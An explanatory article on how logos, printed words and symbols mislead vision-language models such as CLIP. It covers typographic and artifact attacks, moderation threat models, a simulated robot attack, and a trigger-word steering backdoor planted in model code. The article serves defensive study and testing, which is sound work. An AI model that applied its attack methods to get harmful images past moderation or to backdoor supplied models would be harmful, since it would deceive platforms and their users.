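# Attacks on vision-language models through logos and other symbols, and the defences against them

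## How vision-language models come to connect symbols with words

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes both images and text as input. Some VLMs score how well a picture and a phrase match, and others write answers to questions about a picture. Developers have built them into systems that look for hateful posts, fake news, illegal outdoor advertising and unknown objects on the road.

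These models learn from images and captions collected from the web, where logos are common. A VLM therefore learns to recognise logos as well as everyday objects, and to associate them with what people tend to write next to them, such as names, products or moods. Someone who adds a logo to a picture can sometimes exploit such an association to change what the model reports, without altering the rest of the picture. How well this works depends on the type of model, the kind of association and the system's task.

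### Models that score a match

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021, consists of two networks side by side. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, a vector. A text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length (512 numbers in one widely used version). The match score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

score = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

Here v is the image vector, t is the text vector, v · t is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and ‖v‖ and ‖t‖ are their lengths. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on direction. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

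To classify a picture with CLIP, an operator writes a list of candidate labels, scores the picture against each one and picks the label with the highest score. The operator can change the list without retraining the model, which largely explains CLIP's popularity. However, the procedure can only return a label from the list.

As a simplified example, suppose the vectors have just two entries, the first for "backpack" and the second for "coffee cup", so the label vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A photograph of a backpack on a café table has the vector (0.8, 0.6). It scores 0.80 for "backpack" and 0.60 for "coffee cup", so the best label is "backpack". Now suppose someone pastes a coffee chain's logo into an empty corner of the photograph, which adds 0.3 to the second entry. The vector becomes (0.8, 0.9), with a length of about 1.20. Dividing by that length gives scores of 0.66 for "backpack"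 and 0.75 for "coffee cup", so the best label is now "coffee cup", even though the pixels showing the backpack have not changed.

A real encoder does not simply add a logo's contribution to the rest, and real scores are lower (a matching web caption gets roughly 0.3). But as in the example, a real encoder has to compress the whole picture into a single vector, and *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) explains that it has to discard spatial information to do so. When scoring starts, nothing in the vector marks the coffee evidence as coming from a sticker in the corner and the backpack evidence from the middle.

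### Models that write an answer

A generative VLM has three parts. An image encoder, often CLIP's own, turns the picture into a series of vectors, one for each patch or region. A projector converts each of these into a vector the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model then uses the converted vectors and the user's question to produce an answer word by word. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, write the first two steps as Z = Proj(Vision(image)), where each row of Z is one converted vector, or visual token.

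A generative VLM can respond to a logo with any word in its vocabulary because it is not limited to a list of labels. Optical character recognition (OCR) software extracts only the characters written in an image, whereas a generative VLM turns both a picture of the word "Nike" and a picture of the swoosh into word-like vectors for its language model. If the two sets of vectors are similar enough, the language model has little basis for telling them apart. Li and colleagues argue that training the projector produces this similarity, because it aligns a logo's appearance with the vector for its name.

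The projector may not be the only part of the model that translates image features into words. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes individual units inside a language model that activate on particular image features and make related words more likely to be predicted next, even though the model had learned from text alone. Removing an unwanted link may therefore require repairs to more than one part of the model.

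### What captions teach

CLIP learns by matching images with their captions. For each batch of images and captions, training adjusts both encoders so that each image scores high with its own caption and low with the others. This reinforces any feature that helps to pick out the right caption. If one caption in the batch contains "McDonald's", a pair of yellow arches is a simple and reliable way to find its image, and the model can use it without understanding restaurants.

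Captions that repeat words printed in the picture give the model an even easier clue. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion web images with captions. They ran text-recognition software over all of it. About 55% of the images contained text, and about 61% of those shared at least one word with their caption. (The paper's introduction gives "over 90%" for this last figure, which does not match its own table.) About 15% of all caption words appeared in the image exactly, and about 30% did when near matches were included to allow for recognition errors.

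Lin and colleagues then checked whether CLIP's scores depend on the repeated text. They painted over the text in the images, filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and scored the images against their captions again. The average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over similar areas in random places lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop comes from losing the words rather than from damage to the picture. Some images, though, matched their captions better without the text.

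Filtering the dataset with CLIP also reinforces the models' reliance on text. LAION's curators kept only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored at 0.28 or higher. CLIP tends to score a picture higher when the caption repeats the text in it, so the filter favoured such pairs, and the next generation of models learned from the filtered data. OpenCLIP, a family of CLIP-type models trained on LAION-2B, relied on text even more than OpenAI's CLIP when Lin and colleagues tested both with words on a blank background.

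The best evidence that captions teach CLIP to spot text comes from retraining. Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models under identical settings on different subsets of LAION-2B. The models trained on images whose captions repeat the text visible in the image became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability on ordinary image-and-text tasks.

All of this concerns letters, and extending it to logos is an inference, though a fairly safe one. A brand's emblem often appears beside its written name, and the caption repeats the name, so the emblem also comes to predict the name, even where it later appears alone. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) likewise traces such links to the amount of branding in web data. Logos also occur in training sets as whole images. *SLANT* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2024) collected them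 by taking the 1% of a 12-million-image collection that best matched phrases describing logos. This gave about 87,000 images, and in a hand check of 200 of them, only 2% were not logos. Because the cut-off determined the number of images, that number does not estimate how common logos are, but the result does show that they are easy to find.

### Four kinds of link

Sorting these associations by what each symbol evokes is useful because a link that is knowledge in one system can be a defect in another.

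Vision-language models can link a symbol to a name. Li and colleagues report that models shown McDonald's golden arches without any lettering often gave the company's name and described it as text visible in the image. They call this logo hallucination and measured it across several kinds of logo.

A model may connect a logo with the object it depicts. Ferrari's badge shows a prancing horse, so a model might answer "horse" when someone asks what is in a photograph of the car. *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Miller Noever, 2021) gives the similar example of the airline Qantas, whose kangaroo logo can disguise an aircraft as an animal.

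An emblem resembling that of Chanel or Lancôme may lead a model to describe the product, or the whole scene, as "elegant" or "premium". Li and colleagues report this from a qualitative case study, without saying how often it happens. Logos can also prompt hostile judgements. Qraitem and colleagues searched through logos with *SLANT* and found, among other results, that an Adidas logo made a model more likely to call a person greedy.

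**Symbol to an unrelated class.** A model can link a symbol to a class only because the two happened to appear together in the training data. The symbol doesn't name or depict the class, and it has no reputation that would explain the link. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, and the standard example is a watermark that makes image classifiers predict "carton".

Links from symbols to names and depicted objects are mostly useful. Goh and colleagues point out that captioning photographs from the web takes cultural knowledge, since a person who could not recognise a sport or a politician would caption such pictures badly. The same applies to brands. A shopper who photographs a shoe wants the maker's name even if it is not printed on the side, and a model that connects the kangaroo logo with kangaroos can help someone search for pictures of it. These links cause errors when the task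 is narrower than identifying what a picture relates to. A system that transcribes labels must not add a name that isn't printed, and a wildlife camera must not count an airliner with a kangaroo logo as a kangaroo.

Judgement links have far fewer legitimate uses. They may be useful in market research, where a brand's reputation is the subject of study, but a system that grades the quality of goods or the harmfulness of a post should not base its grade on an emblem. A link from a watermark to cartons is useless outside the dataset that produced it.

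Researchers have traced the carton case to ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection on which a generation of image classifiers learned 1,000 classes. Many training photographs in its "carton" class carry watermarks in Chinese characters. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports earlier researchers' finding that VGG16, a widely distributed network, used those watermarks as a cue for the class. The same photographs often had a web address or date stamp in the bottom-right corner, but the network probably never learned to use it because routine preprocessing crops the corners away.

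Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested how widespread the problem is by stamping 998 ImageNet pictures with random seven-character strings in Chinese, Latin or Hindi script, or in digits. For 20 networks, they measured how well each class's output separated stamped pictures from clean ones. With Latin, Hindi and digits, the most responsive classes were ones that naturally involve text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". With Chinese characters, the responses were much stronger and came from classes that do not naturally involve text, including "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In one network, GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive. Because the strings were random, the networks must have been responding to the look of the script rather than its meaning.

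None of those 20 networks had a text encoder or had learned from captions. A network can learn to connect a mark with a label simply because the two appear together in its training data, and captions supply such pairings on a far larger scale. Both papers by Qraitem and colleagues cite earlier work that found the watermark-to-carton error in CLIP as well.

The four kinds also overlap, and finding that a symbol changes an answer does not show why. In *SLANT*, one logo that pushed CLIP towards "traffic light" contained colours similar to a traffic light's, so visual resemblance may explain the effect better than where the logo had appeared.

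### The demonstrations of 2021

Researchers noticed these associations within weeks of CLIP's release. Alec Radford, who developed the model, was the first to observe that it was learning to read text in images. Goh and colleagues then examined which pictures most activated single neurons near the output of the image encoder. Many neurons responded to a subject in whatever form it appeared. The best known responded to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costume, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to the written word "spider". Others responded similarly to particular brands. In a sample of 50 neurons, the team judged 76% to be interpretable.

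If a drawing, a photograph and a word all activate the same neuron, the word might be able to stand in for the object. OpenAI's team tested this with pen and paper, sticking handwritten labels on household items. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows the best-known example, an apple with a note reading "iPod", which CLIP classified as an iPod. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a post accompanying the research, named the technique the typographic attack, in which written words are placed in an image so that the model follows them instead of the depicted object.

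*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* tested the effect of overlaying text at eight fixed positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed around 7 or 8% of the pixels. The pictures were classified with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features, and an attack succeeded if it changed the top answer to the target class. The word "trash" changed the answer to "waste container" for 95.4% of pictures, "shark" changed it to "great white shark" for 62.2%, and "meow" changed it to "Siamese cat" for 46.5%.

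The test most like a logo attack stamped three dollar signs on photographs. One neuron responded to piggy banks and also to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign, and the model answered "piggy bank" in 36.4% of cases. That is well below the rate for "trash", but a dollar sign doesn't spell a word and works only through association. In 2025, Qraitem and colleagues reserved "typographic attack" for text that matches the target class and introduced "artifact attack" for pushing a model towards a class with a logo, a graphic or text that does not name it. By that definition, the dollar-sign test, done four years earlier, was an artifact attack.

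CLIP had to pick one label for the apple from a fixed list, and no label on it read "an apple with a note saying iPod". Its choice shows that it matched the picture more closely to "iPod" than to "Granny Smith", but not that the image vector had lost all information about the apple. A deployed system that acts on the top label makes the same error either way, but if the information is still there, a longer or better list of labels may recover the right answer.

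Later the same year, Noever and Miller Noever extended the idea from words to icons, comparing CLIP with ResNeXt, a classifier that works from images alone. They report single pictures with no success rates, so their results show that such errors can happen but not how often. Variants of the golden arches could make CLIP answer "pizza", and dollar signs placed over a sign asking for help with hunger again produced "piggy bank". The most telling case is the caduceus, a staff with two snakes, which CLIP labelled "stethoscope" and ResNeXt labelled "hook". The caduceus belongs to Hermes but is often mistaken for the proper emblem of medicine, the single-snaked rod of Asclepius. When the researchers supplied the correct emblem, CLIP answered "hook" too.

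## Who the attacker is and what each system exposes

In the 2021 demonstrations, the researchers chose the photograph, the symbol and the list of possible answers. Someone attacking a deployed system rarely controls all three. A seller can put any logo on a product photo but may not see how the marketplace's model scores it. A passer-by can wear a printed shirt in front of a camera but cannot decide how large the print appears in the frame. The risk from a symbol therefore depends on both the model and the system around it. A threat model records who might attack that system, what they could do and what would happen if they succeeded.

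For symbols, it should answer four questions:

1. What does the attacker want the model to answer?
2. Where can the attacker put a symbol?
3. What does the attacker know about the model?
4. What does the system do with the answer?

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides standard terms for the attacker's aims, access and knowledge. The report is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application, so each operator has to work out how much harm a wrong answer would do.

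NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) also has an index that gives each type of attack an ID number. Since June 2025, the report's web page has listed an error on the page where the index begins, so it is worth checking for corrections before copying these numbers.

### What the attacker wants

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by what they damage. An integrity violation makes a system produce answers that serve the attacker. An availability breakdown keeps other users from getting timely and reliable service, and a privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its training data. For generative systems the taxonomy adds misuse, where someone gets around a developer's safeguards against harmful uses.

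Most symbol attacks are integrity violations by evasion, meaning the attacker alters an input to a finished model instead of interfering with its training. That description is too vague to test, so a threat model should also name the answer the attacker wants. Someone posting a prohibited picture needs the verdict "harmless", because the platform will still block the post if a logo changes the model's verdict from "violence" to "nudity". A prankster who wants to embarrass a museum through its captioning tool succeeds with any silly caption. A test that counts every changed answer as a success therefore measures the prankster's chances but overstates those of the person posting the prohibited picture.

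### Where the symbol gets in

Systems that accept pictures from strangers give an attacker the most freedom. Someone who uploads an image controls every pixel, including the size and position of any logo, but the platform may resize or crop the file. The operator of a web page also controls the layout around the logo, which matters for phishing detectors that examine screenshots. Someone who puts a symbol on clothing, a package or a wall controls much less, because distance, angle and lighting affect what reaches the camera. NIST calls all of these testing data control, where "testing data" includes whatever the model receives once it is in use.

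An attacker with training data control may also reach the model before it is deployed, for example by publishing captioned images and waiting for a dataset's collectors to pick them up. The taxonomy treats control over labels as a separate capability, because an attacker who can add training examples cannot always choose their labels. This restriction does little to protect models that learn from web captions, since whoever posts an image can usually write its caption too.

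An attacker could use such access to plant a new link between a symbol and a word, then show the symbol to the finished model. This is a backdoor attack, and it requires control of both the training data and later inputs. Ordinary symbol attacks don't need the planting step because they use links the model has already learned from web data.

### A backdoor in the model's code

The remaining point of entry is the model file itself. Few organisations train their own VLM. They download one, and the download can include program code as well as learned weights. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, studied what a dishonest supplier could do with that code. They added a few lines that look for a chosen word, the trigger, in the text the model receives. A layer that would normally produce the vector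 φ(x) for an input x then produces

φ(x) + T(x) · s

Here T(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and s is a fixed vector that pushes the model towards the attacker's answer. The researchers computed s by averaging the layer's output over examples of the wanted concept and subtracting the average over other examples. Without the trigger, the added term is zero and the model behaves as before, so ordinary accuracy tests do not detect the attack.

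In one experiment imitating covert advertising, the attacker wanted the model to call every car a BMW when triggered by the word "car". Researchers tested altered versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, two openly available generative VLMs, on 7,517 photographs of other makes. LLaVA named BMW instead of the true make for 99.8% of them, and Qwen3-VL for 99.1%. Accuracy without the trigger did not change.

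These rates show what an attacker can do by changing the model's code before the victim installs it. The attacker needs no access to the training data, the victim's own data or the victim's system. The trigger was text in every experiment, so the rates do not show that a logo could have the same effect. A defender could therefore miss this backdoor even after pasting hundreds of logos onto test pictures, or if the test questions always said "vehicle" instead of "car".

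Reading the code does not reliably reveal a backdoor. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and altered versions of the files that define two models. None of them raised a security concern at first. After a warning that a backdoor might be present, one person found it, in one of the two models. The sample is small, but the task was easier than a real audit because the researchers had already picked out the relevant files.

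A detector that tracked how the model's internal vectors changed from layer to layer did better. In a separate test where the trigger made Qwen3-VL refuse to answer, the detector caught all 500 triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. The researchers report no such result for the BMW backdoor, and they warn that an attacker could spread the change over several layers to hide it. An organisation can also compare downloaded code with the original developer's release, which would reveal changes made by someone else but not a backdoor that the developer had included.

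### What the attacker knows

NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing beyond what normal use reveals. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls anywhere in between. For symbol attacks, it helps to be more specific about what the attacker can see.

Many attackers can only send images and see the final answer, and some cannot do even that. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assume an attacker who never queries the system and knows little more than the deployed model's name.

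Class scores give an attacker much more information than answers alone. The photograph of a backpack in the earlier example scored 0.80 for "backpack" and 0.60 for "coffee cup". Suppose the attacker pastes in a smaller coffee logo that adds 0.1 to the second entry of the image vector instead of 0.3. The scores become 0.75 and 0.66, so the label is still "backpack". An attacker who sees only the label learns that the attempt failed, while one who sees the scores also learns that the logo moved them toward "coffee cup" and that a larger logo might work.

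An attacker who has a model's full weights can run it privately as often as they like and calculate which changes to an image would change its output most. Few outsiders have the weights of a commercial system, but a substitute model may be good enough. The attacker searches for effective symbols on a model they can download, then tries the best ones on the target. This method suits symbols well because many models learn from similar web data and many generative VLMs reuse CLIP's image encoder. The attacker still has to test whether a particular symbol works on the target.

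A system may also reveal more than its operator intends. If a marketplace rejects listings within seconds, an attacker can use listings to query its model, and if it shows sellers a confidence percentage, the attacker also gets scores. Even when outsiders have little information, Vassilev and colleagues consider white-box attacks worth analysing because they test a system against the worst case.

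### How symbols differ from other image attacks

A typographic attack takes the least preparation, because the attacker only writes the desired answer in the image and doesn't need to know the model's weights. Anyone who looks at the image can see the word, and OCR can usually extract it, so a defender can search for it.

Pixel noise is much harder to produce and to notice. The attacker changes many pixels by tiny amounts, calculated to change the model's output, while a person still sees the original picture. The attacker needs the model's weights, a substitute model or many queries, and also precise control over the image file. Resizing or recompressing the file may spoil the effect.

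An attacker can also place a written instruction in the scene, such as a sign telling a delivery robot to turn back. This works only on models that follow instructions, and CLIP does not. As in a typographic attack, the writing is visible to people and to OCR, but it may look ordinary on a poster or paper bag.

An attacker using a textless symbol doesn't need to add words or calculate pixels, but the model must have learned to link the symbol to a useful concept. The attacker has to guess such a link from a brand's reputation or search through a collection of logos, as Qraitem and colleagues did. The symbol is visible, but a reviewer who notices a small sportswear logo in the corner of a photo has little reason to be suspicious. OCR finds no text to flag, and a logo detector may identify the brand without showing whether it affected the answer, so the defender has to compare the model's answers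 with and without the logo.

These categories can overlap. Many logos contain lettering, and if such a logo changes a model's answer, the cause may be the written name, the emblem or both.

### What the system does with the answer

A wrong label in a photo search wastes a little time, but it can do more damage if the system stores the label or acts on it. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) follows such an error through a simulated household robot. The attack used printed words rather than textless symbols, so the study is evidence about the consequences of a wrong label, not about how effectively logos cause one.

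The robot's task was to find a named object in a furnished home, pick it up and carry it to another place. One component detected objects and their positions, and CLIP compared each object with the requested object's name. If the best match scored above 0.28, the robot recorded it as the target in a 3D map of the home. The simulated attacker left a sticker with the target's name on it on a flat surface along the robot's route, closer to the starting point than the real object was.

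Without an attack, the robot completed 10 of the benchmark's 1,199 tasks, and in another 49 it failed only at the final step of putting the object down. The researchers used these 59 tasks to evaluate the attack because a failure in any of the others might have had nothing to do with the sticker. With the sticker in place, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 tasks (67.8%). It picked up the sticker itself in 37 of those cases and a knife standing in front of the sticker in the other three. It delivered the wrong item in seven of the 40 cases, and in the other 33 it carried the item to the destination but failed to put it down.

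The error persisted because the robot stored it in its map. In several tasks the robot recorded the sticker as its target, explored for several more seconds, then returned to the stored position and grasped the object without checking it again. Iranmanesh and Liu propose three remedies but report no tests of them: requiring several views before storing a label, treating labels from pictures that contain printed text as unreliable, and running the classifier again just before the grasp. Running the same classifier again might not help much, because the sticker was still in view when the robot reached for it. Raising the threshold would not separate stickers from real targets either, as both scored between 0.28 and 0.30.

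Several choices made the attack easier than it would be in a real home. The original robot software does not use CLIP and, according to the researchers, is not vulnerable to printed words. They added CLIP to represent newer robots that rely on similar models. They also placed the stickers in clear view, facing the direction from which they expected the robot to approach. Each sticker named the exact object for that task, whereas a visitor would have to guess what the owner would ask for. An attacker using a textless symbol would also have to find one that CLIP links to "cup" about as strongly as it links the printed word.

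### Where the risks differ

The table applies the four questions to six uses of VLMs. Its entries are plausible scenarios, not recorded incidents. The last column is especially important because a human check only helps if the person sees the cases in which the attack worked.

| Application | Attacker and aim | Entry point | Harm | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image moderation | A user who wants a prohibited picture to pass as harmless | Uploaded image | The picture stays online | Reviewers see flagged and reported pictures, but not those that passed |
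| Product and counterfeit auditing | A seller who wants to list a fake or misbranded item | Product photo, or the product itself | Buyers receive counterfeits | Auditors see doubtful listings; buyers may complain later |
| Phishing detection | The operator of a fake login page who wants to avoid a brand match | Logo and layout of a web page | Visitors give away passwords | Often only the visitor, whom the page is designed to deceive |
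| Surveillance | Someone who wants the system to overlook or misdescribe them | Clothing, bag, vehicle or poster | A missed event or a false alarm | Guards who check alarms may never see a missed event |
| Robots | A visitor or insider who wants the robot to act wrongly | Sticker or object in the robot's surroundings | The robot fetches the wrong object or moves unsafely | Often nobody until the robot has acted |
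| Image captioning | An advertiser or prankster who wants a false or flattering description | Uploaded image or web page | Readers and search tools receive a wrong description | An editor may check; a blind user cannot compare the caption with the picture |

Product auditing is unusual because recognising logos is a large part of the job. Liang, Fei and colleagues (2025) developed a method for online marketplaces in *Logo-VGR*. A separate program finds logos in the product photos and retrieves three similar ones from a very large database. The VLM then picks the one that matches or answers "none of the above", so it does not have to name a brand from memory.

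The training method affects how well a model recognises brands it has not seen before. When the researchers trained a medium-sized version of the VLM Qwen2.5-VL on correct answers alone, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 82.5% on familiar brands but fell from 81.7% to 78.7% on unfamiliar ones. Their method, which also rewards the model for locating the logo and reasoning well, reached 83.3% on familiar brands and 92.0% on unfamiliar ones. These figures measure recognition, not resistance to a seller who designs a picture to mislead the model.

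Giving the model only four possible answers limits such a seller, because no symbol can make the model choose a brand outside the list. But the seller might influence which brands get onto the list, such as by adding a second, more prominent logo. Even a correct match only identifies the brand shown on the product, which could still be a good counterfeit with the right logo.

A model may also judge the quality of goods by imitation emblems. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could exploit the "premium" tone that luxury look-alikes can prompt, but their only support is the qualitative case study mentioned earlier. They ran no attack, so their work doesn't show whether an imitation would change a price, a search ranking or an auditor's decision. They also warn, again without testing it, that misread symbols could make captions less accurate. Operators of systems that write product descriptions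 or grade goods have reason to test for both problems.

### A complete threat model for image moderation

An imaginary social platform uses a VLM to give every uploaded picture a harm score between 0 and 1. Pictures that score below 0.5 go online immediately, and human reviewers decide on the rest.

The attacker is an ordinary user who wants to advertise a prohibited product. They need a score below 0.5 for a picture that would otherwise score higher. In NIST's terms, this is an integrity violation by evasion.

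The attackers submit pictures through the upload form. They can choose any logo, size and position, and they can post variations of the picture from several accounts. They cannot cover the product, because customers have to recognise it. A fair test should have the same limit, since a logo that covers half the picture might lower the score simply by hiding the evidence.

The attacker cannot see the weights or the scores but can see whether a post appears immediately, so each upload works as a yes-or-no query. They can use an openly available CLIP model to find promising logos before trying them on the platform. To be cautious, the platform should assume that the attacker knows which image encoder it uses.

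The system's main weakness is that it publishes low-scoring pictures without review. Suppose a logo lowers harm scores by 0.15. A picture that scored 0.90 drops to 0.75 and still goes to a reviewer, who can recognise the product, but one that scored 0.60 drops to 0.45 and goes online unchecked. Human review therefore catches the clearest violations but misses borderline ones until another user reports them. Sending reviewers a random sample of published pictures would help the platform estimate how many violations it misses.

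The platform can test this threat model by taking prohibited pictures that it currently holds for review, adding a symbol to each without covering the product, and counting how many then score below 0.5. Repeating the test with a meaningless mark of the same size would show whether the choice of symbol matters.

An ordinary user cannot alter the model's code, so the platform's threat model should list a dishonest supplier separately. In another experiment by Briglia and colleagues, the trigger word "image" made both LLaVA and Qwen3-VL call harmful images harmless every time. If the platform's standard question were "Is this image harmful?", every check would activate the backdoor, and a test with known harmful pictures would expose it. A backdoor with a rarer trigger would stay hidden until someone put that trigger into the prompt. An uploader could do that if the platform added users' captions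 to its question, so the threat model should list the caption, as well as the picture, as a way in.

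## Testing whether a model reads a logo or recognises it

An operator can check a model for logo associations before anyone attacks the system by showing it pictures and asking what text it can see. The test is useful only if reading and recognising a picture lead to different answers, so most logos are unsuitable. If the model answers "Google" to a picture of Google's name in its usual coloured letters, it may have read the letters or recognised the design.

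Researchers have tested models with logos that contain no text, familiar symbols with a part added or removed, and words with altered spelling. A model may name the brand from a logo without text, which is often what the user wants, but it may also claim that the name is written in the picture. When a symbol or word has been altered, the model may report the usual version instead of the one shown.

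### Logos without text

Li and colleagues took the pictures for their logo test from LogoDet-3K, a public collection of logo images. Two trained annotators sorted the logos into three groups. Pure-symbol logos, such as Apple's apple, contain no characters. Pure-text logos, such as Coca-Cola's, consist only of lettering, and hybrid logos combine a symbol with words. The researchers asked each model for the visible text and calculated two scores:

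text accuracy = pure-text logos transcribed exactly / all pure-text logos

hallucination rate = pure-symbol logos for which the model reported text / all pure-symbol logos

| Model | Hallucination rate on pure-symbol logos | Text accuracy on pure-text logos |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 52.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.3% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 55.6% | 99.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 66.1% | 99.5% |

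The paper gives the share of pure-symbol logos on which each model reported no text. The hallucination rates in the table are 100% minus that share.

All four models reported text in more than half of the logos that had none, and telling them to extract only text they could visually read did not stop this. An operator who tested them only on logos made of lettering would miss the problem, because the models score almost perfectly on those.

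The hallucination rate does not fully separate naming a brand from claiming to see its name. The answer that "McDonald's" is visible in the bare golden arches is clearly false. But the one-word answer "Nike" could be either a transcription or an identification. Asking separately which brand the logo belongs to would help to tell them apart.

The test also lacks a comparison with invented symbols, which would show how much of the 53–66% depends on recognition. Some models might report text for almost any emblem when asked what text it contains, whether or not they recognise it.

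### Weak points in the detailed results

Li and colleagues also grouped textless logos by colour and shape. Colour made little difference. No model's hallucination rate varied by more than 2.3 percentage points across the six colour groups. All four models hallucinated most often on circular logos and least often on irregular ones. Li and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to produce a name for a circular logo because many famous brands, including car makers, have circular emblems.

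The differences between shapes are too small to support that explanation. For o3, the largest gap of the four models, the rate was 55.1% on circular logos and 51.0% on irregular ones, a difference of 4.1 points. How far such a difference could vary by chance depends on the number of logos. For two rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ logos, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

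According to the paper, each condition had 50 to 200 logos. With 200 of each shape, the calculation is

SE = √( 0.551 × 0.449/200 + 0.510 × 0.490/200 ) ≈ 0.050

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 9.8 points. The true difference could therefore be anywhere from about 6 points in the opposite direction to 14 points in the reported one. With 50 logos of each shape, the margin grows to almost 20 points. Reducing the margin to the size of the reported difference would take more than 1,100 logos of each shape.

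The agreement between the four models is weaker evidence than it seems. If all four were tested on the same logos, and the circular ones happened to include more famous brands, that would have raised the rate for every model. A fair test of shape would compare circular and irregular logos from equally well-known brands.

One of the paper's scores, 99.8%, does not fit its stated sample sizes. With 200 logos, a single mistake gives an accuracy of 99.5%, so 99.8% requires about 500 logos or an average over several runs. Even with 500 logos of each shape, the margin of error would be about 6 points, still more than the reported difference.

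Even if the researchers tested o3 on only 50 textless logos, its 52.7% rate of falsely reporting text would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so these errors would still be common. But a sample that small could not reliably rank the three strongest models, because their rates are only 3 points apart.

A more basic problem is that the scores in the paper's distortion test appear to contradict its conclusion. Li and colleagues changed the logos in nine ways: blurring, sharpening, inverting the colours, mirroring in two directions, rotating by 90, 180 or a random number of degrees, and covering parts with black rectangles. They conclude that hallucination persists under distortion, but their table gives o3 a score of 98.0% on blurred logos. The caption describes the scores as both accuracy on text logos and avoidance of false text on symbols and hybrids, so a high score should mean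 little hallucination.

The values must come mostly or entirely from logos that contain text. Without distortion, o3 avoided reporting text on only 47.3% of pure-symbol logos. If the 98.0% were also for pure symbols, blurring would have removed nearly all the hallucinations, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes. Hallucination may well persist under distortion, but the table does not directly show it.

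Covering parts of the logo was the only distortion with a large effect, lowering the scores to between 50.6% and 59.1%. The table's "total" column does not reflect this drop. For o3 the total is 97.95%, almost exactly the mean of the other eight distortions. Including the covered logos would lower the mean to 93.7%.

Exact matching is also a poor way to score a partly covered word, because it rewards models for recalling the word, which is the behaviour the study set out to detect. If a rectangle hides the middle of "Coca-Cola", a model that fills in the missing letters from memory gets full marks, while one that reports only the letters it can see gets none.

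The main text and the appendix give different settings, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose between them. The main text describes random rotation through a full circle, but the appendix limits it to 45 degrees in either direction. The main text also lets each black rectangle cover up to 30% of the logo's area, while the appendix limits it to 30% of the logo's height and width, which is 9% of the area.

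The paper defines Hard-60, its set of difficult logos, in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, it consists mainly of logos with cursive or decorative lettering that even people find hard to read, but according to the appendix, it consists of textless logos in which at least one model repeatedly reported text. The correct answer is the lettering under the first definition and "no text" under the second, so it is unclear what the models' scores of 87–98% measure. The appendix also lists a logo with "Ω" as its correct text and a note that it contains no characters.

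### Familiar symbols with a change

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models detect changes to familiar things. In one picture, an Adidas-like logo had four stripes instead of the usual three, and the researchers asked models how many there were. A model that relies on what it has learned about Adidas, rather than counting the stripes, will answer "three".

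The pictures covered seven domains: animals with an extra leg, car and shoe logos, national flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions, and grids in which one cell broke the pattern. The five models tested, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every control question about unaltered pictures correctly, so they could recognise the subjects. On the altered pictures, their mean accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual version. Random miscounting would have produced a wider spread of wrong answers.

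The 17.05% usually described as counting accuracy also includes the optical illusions, which had yes-or-no questions. The models scored 50.87% on those, about what they would get by guessing. The mean for the other six domains is 11.4%.

Mean accuracy on altered logos was 17.57% for shoes and 0.44% for cars. Vo and colleagues suggest that cars were harder because the emblem takes up so little of the picture. Such errors matter for product auditing, where an extra stripe may be the clearest sign of a counterfeit. A model that names the right brand but reports the usual number of stripes would miss that sign.

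When the researchers removed the backgrounds, mean accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the share of answers matching the usual version fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. They conclude that the background encourages models to give the familiar answer. It may also have made the details harder to find, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects. Printing the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas" above the four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by 4.49 points, so a written name can strengthen the expectation that a symbol creates.

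Some models reason step by step before they answer. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning to a peak of about 40%, then fell, even though the usual answer became less common. Vo and colleagues call this overthinking. Harder questions may also have led to longer reasoning, so the decline doesn't prove that the extra length caused the errors. For o3, 36.1% of the answers came with no reasoning.

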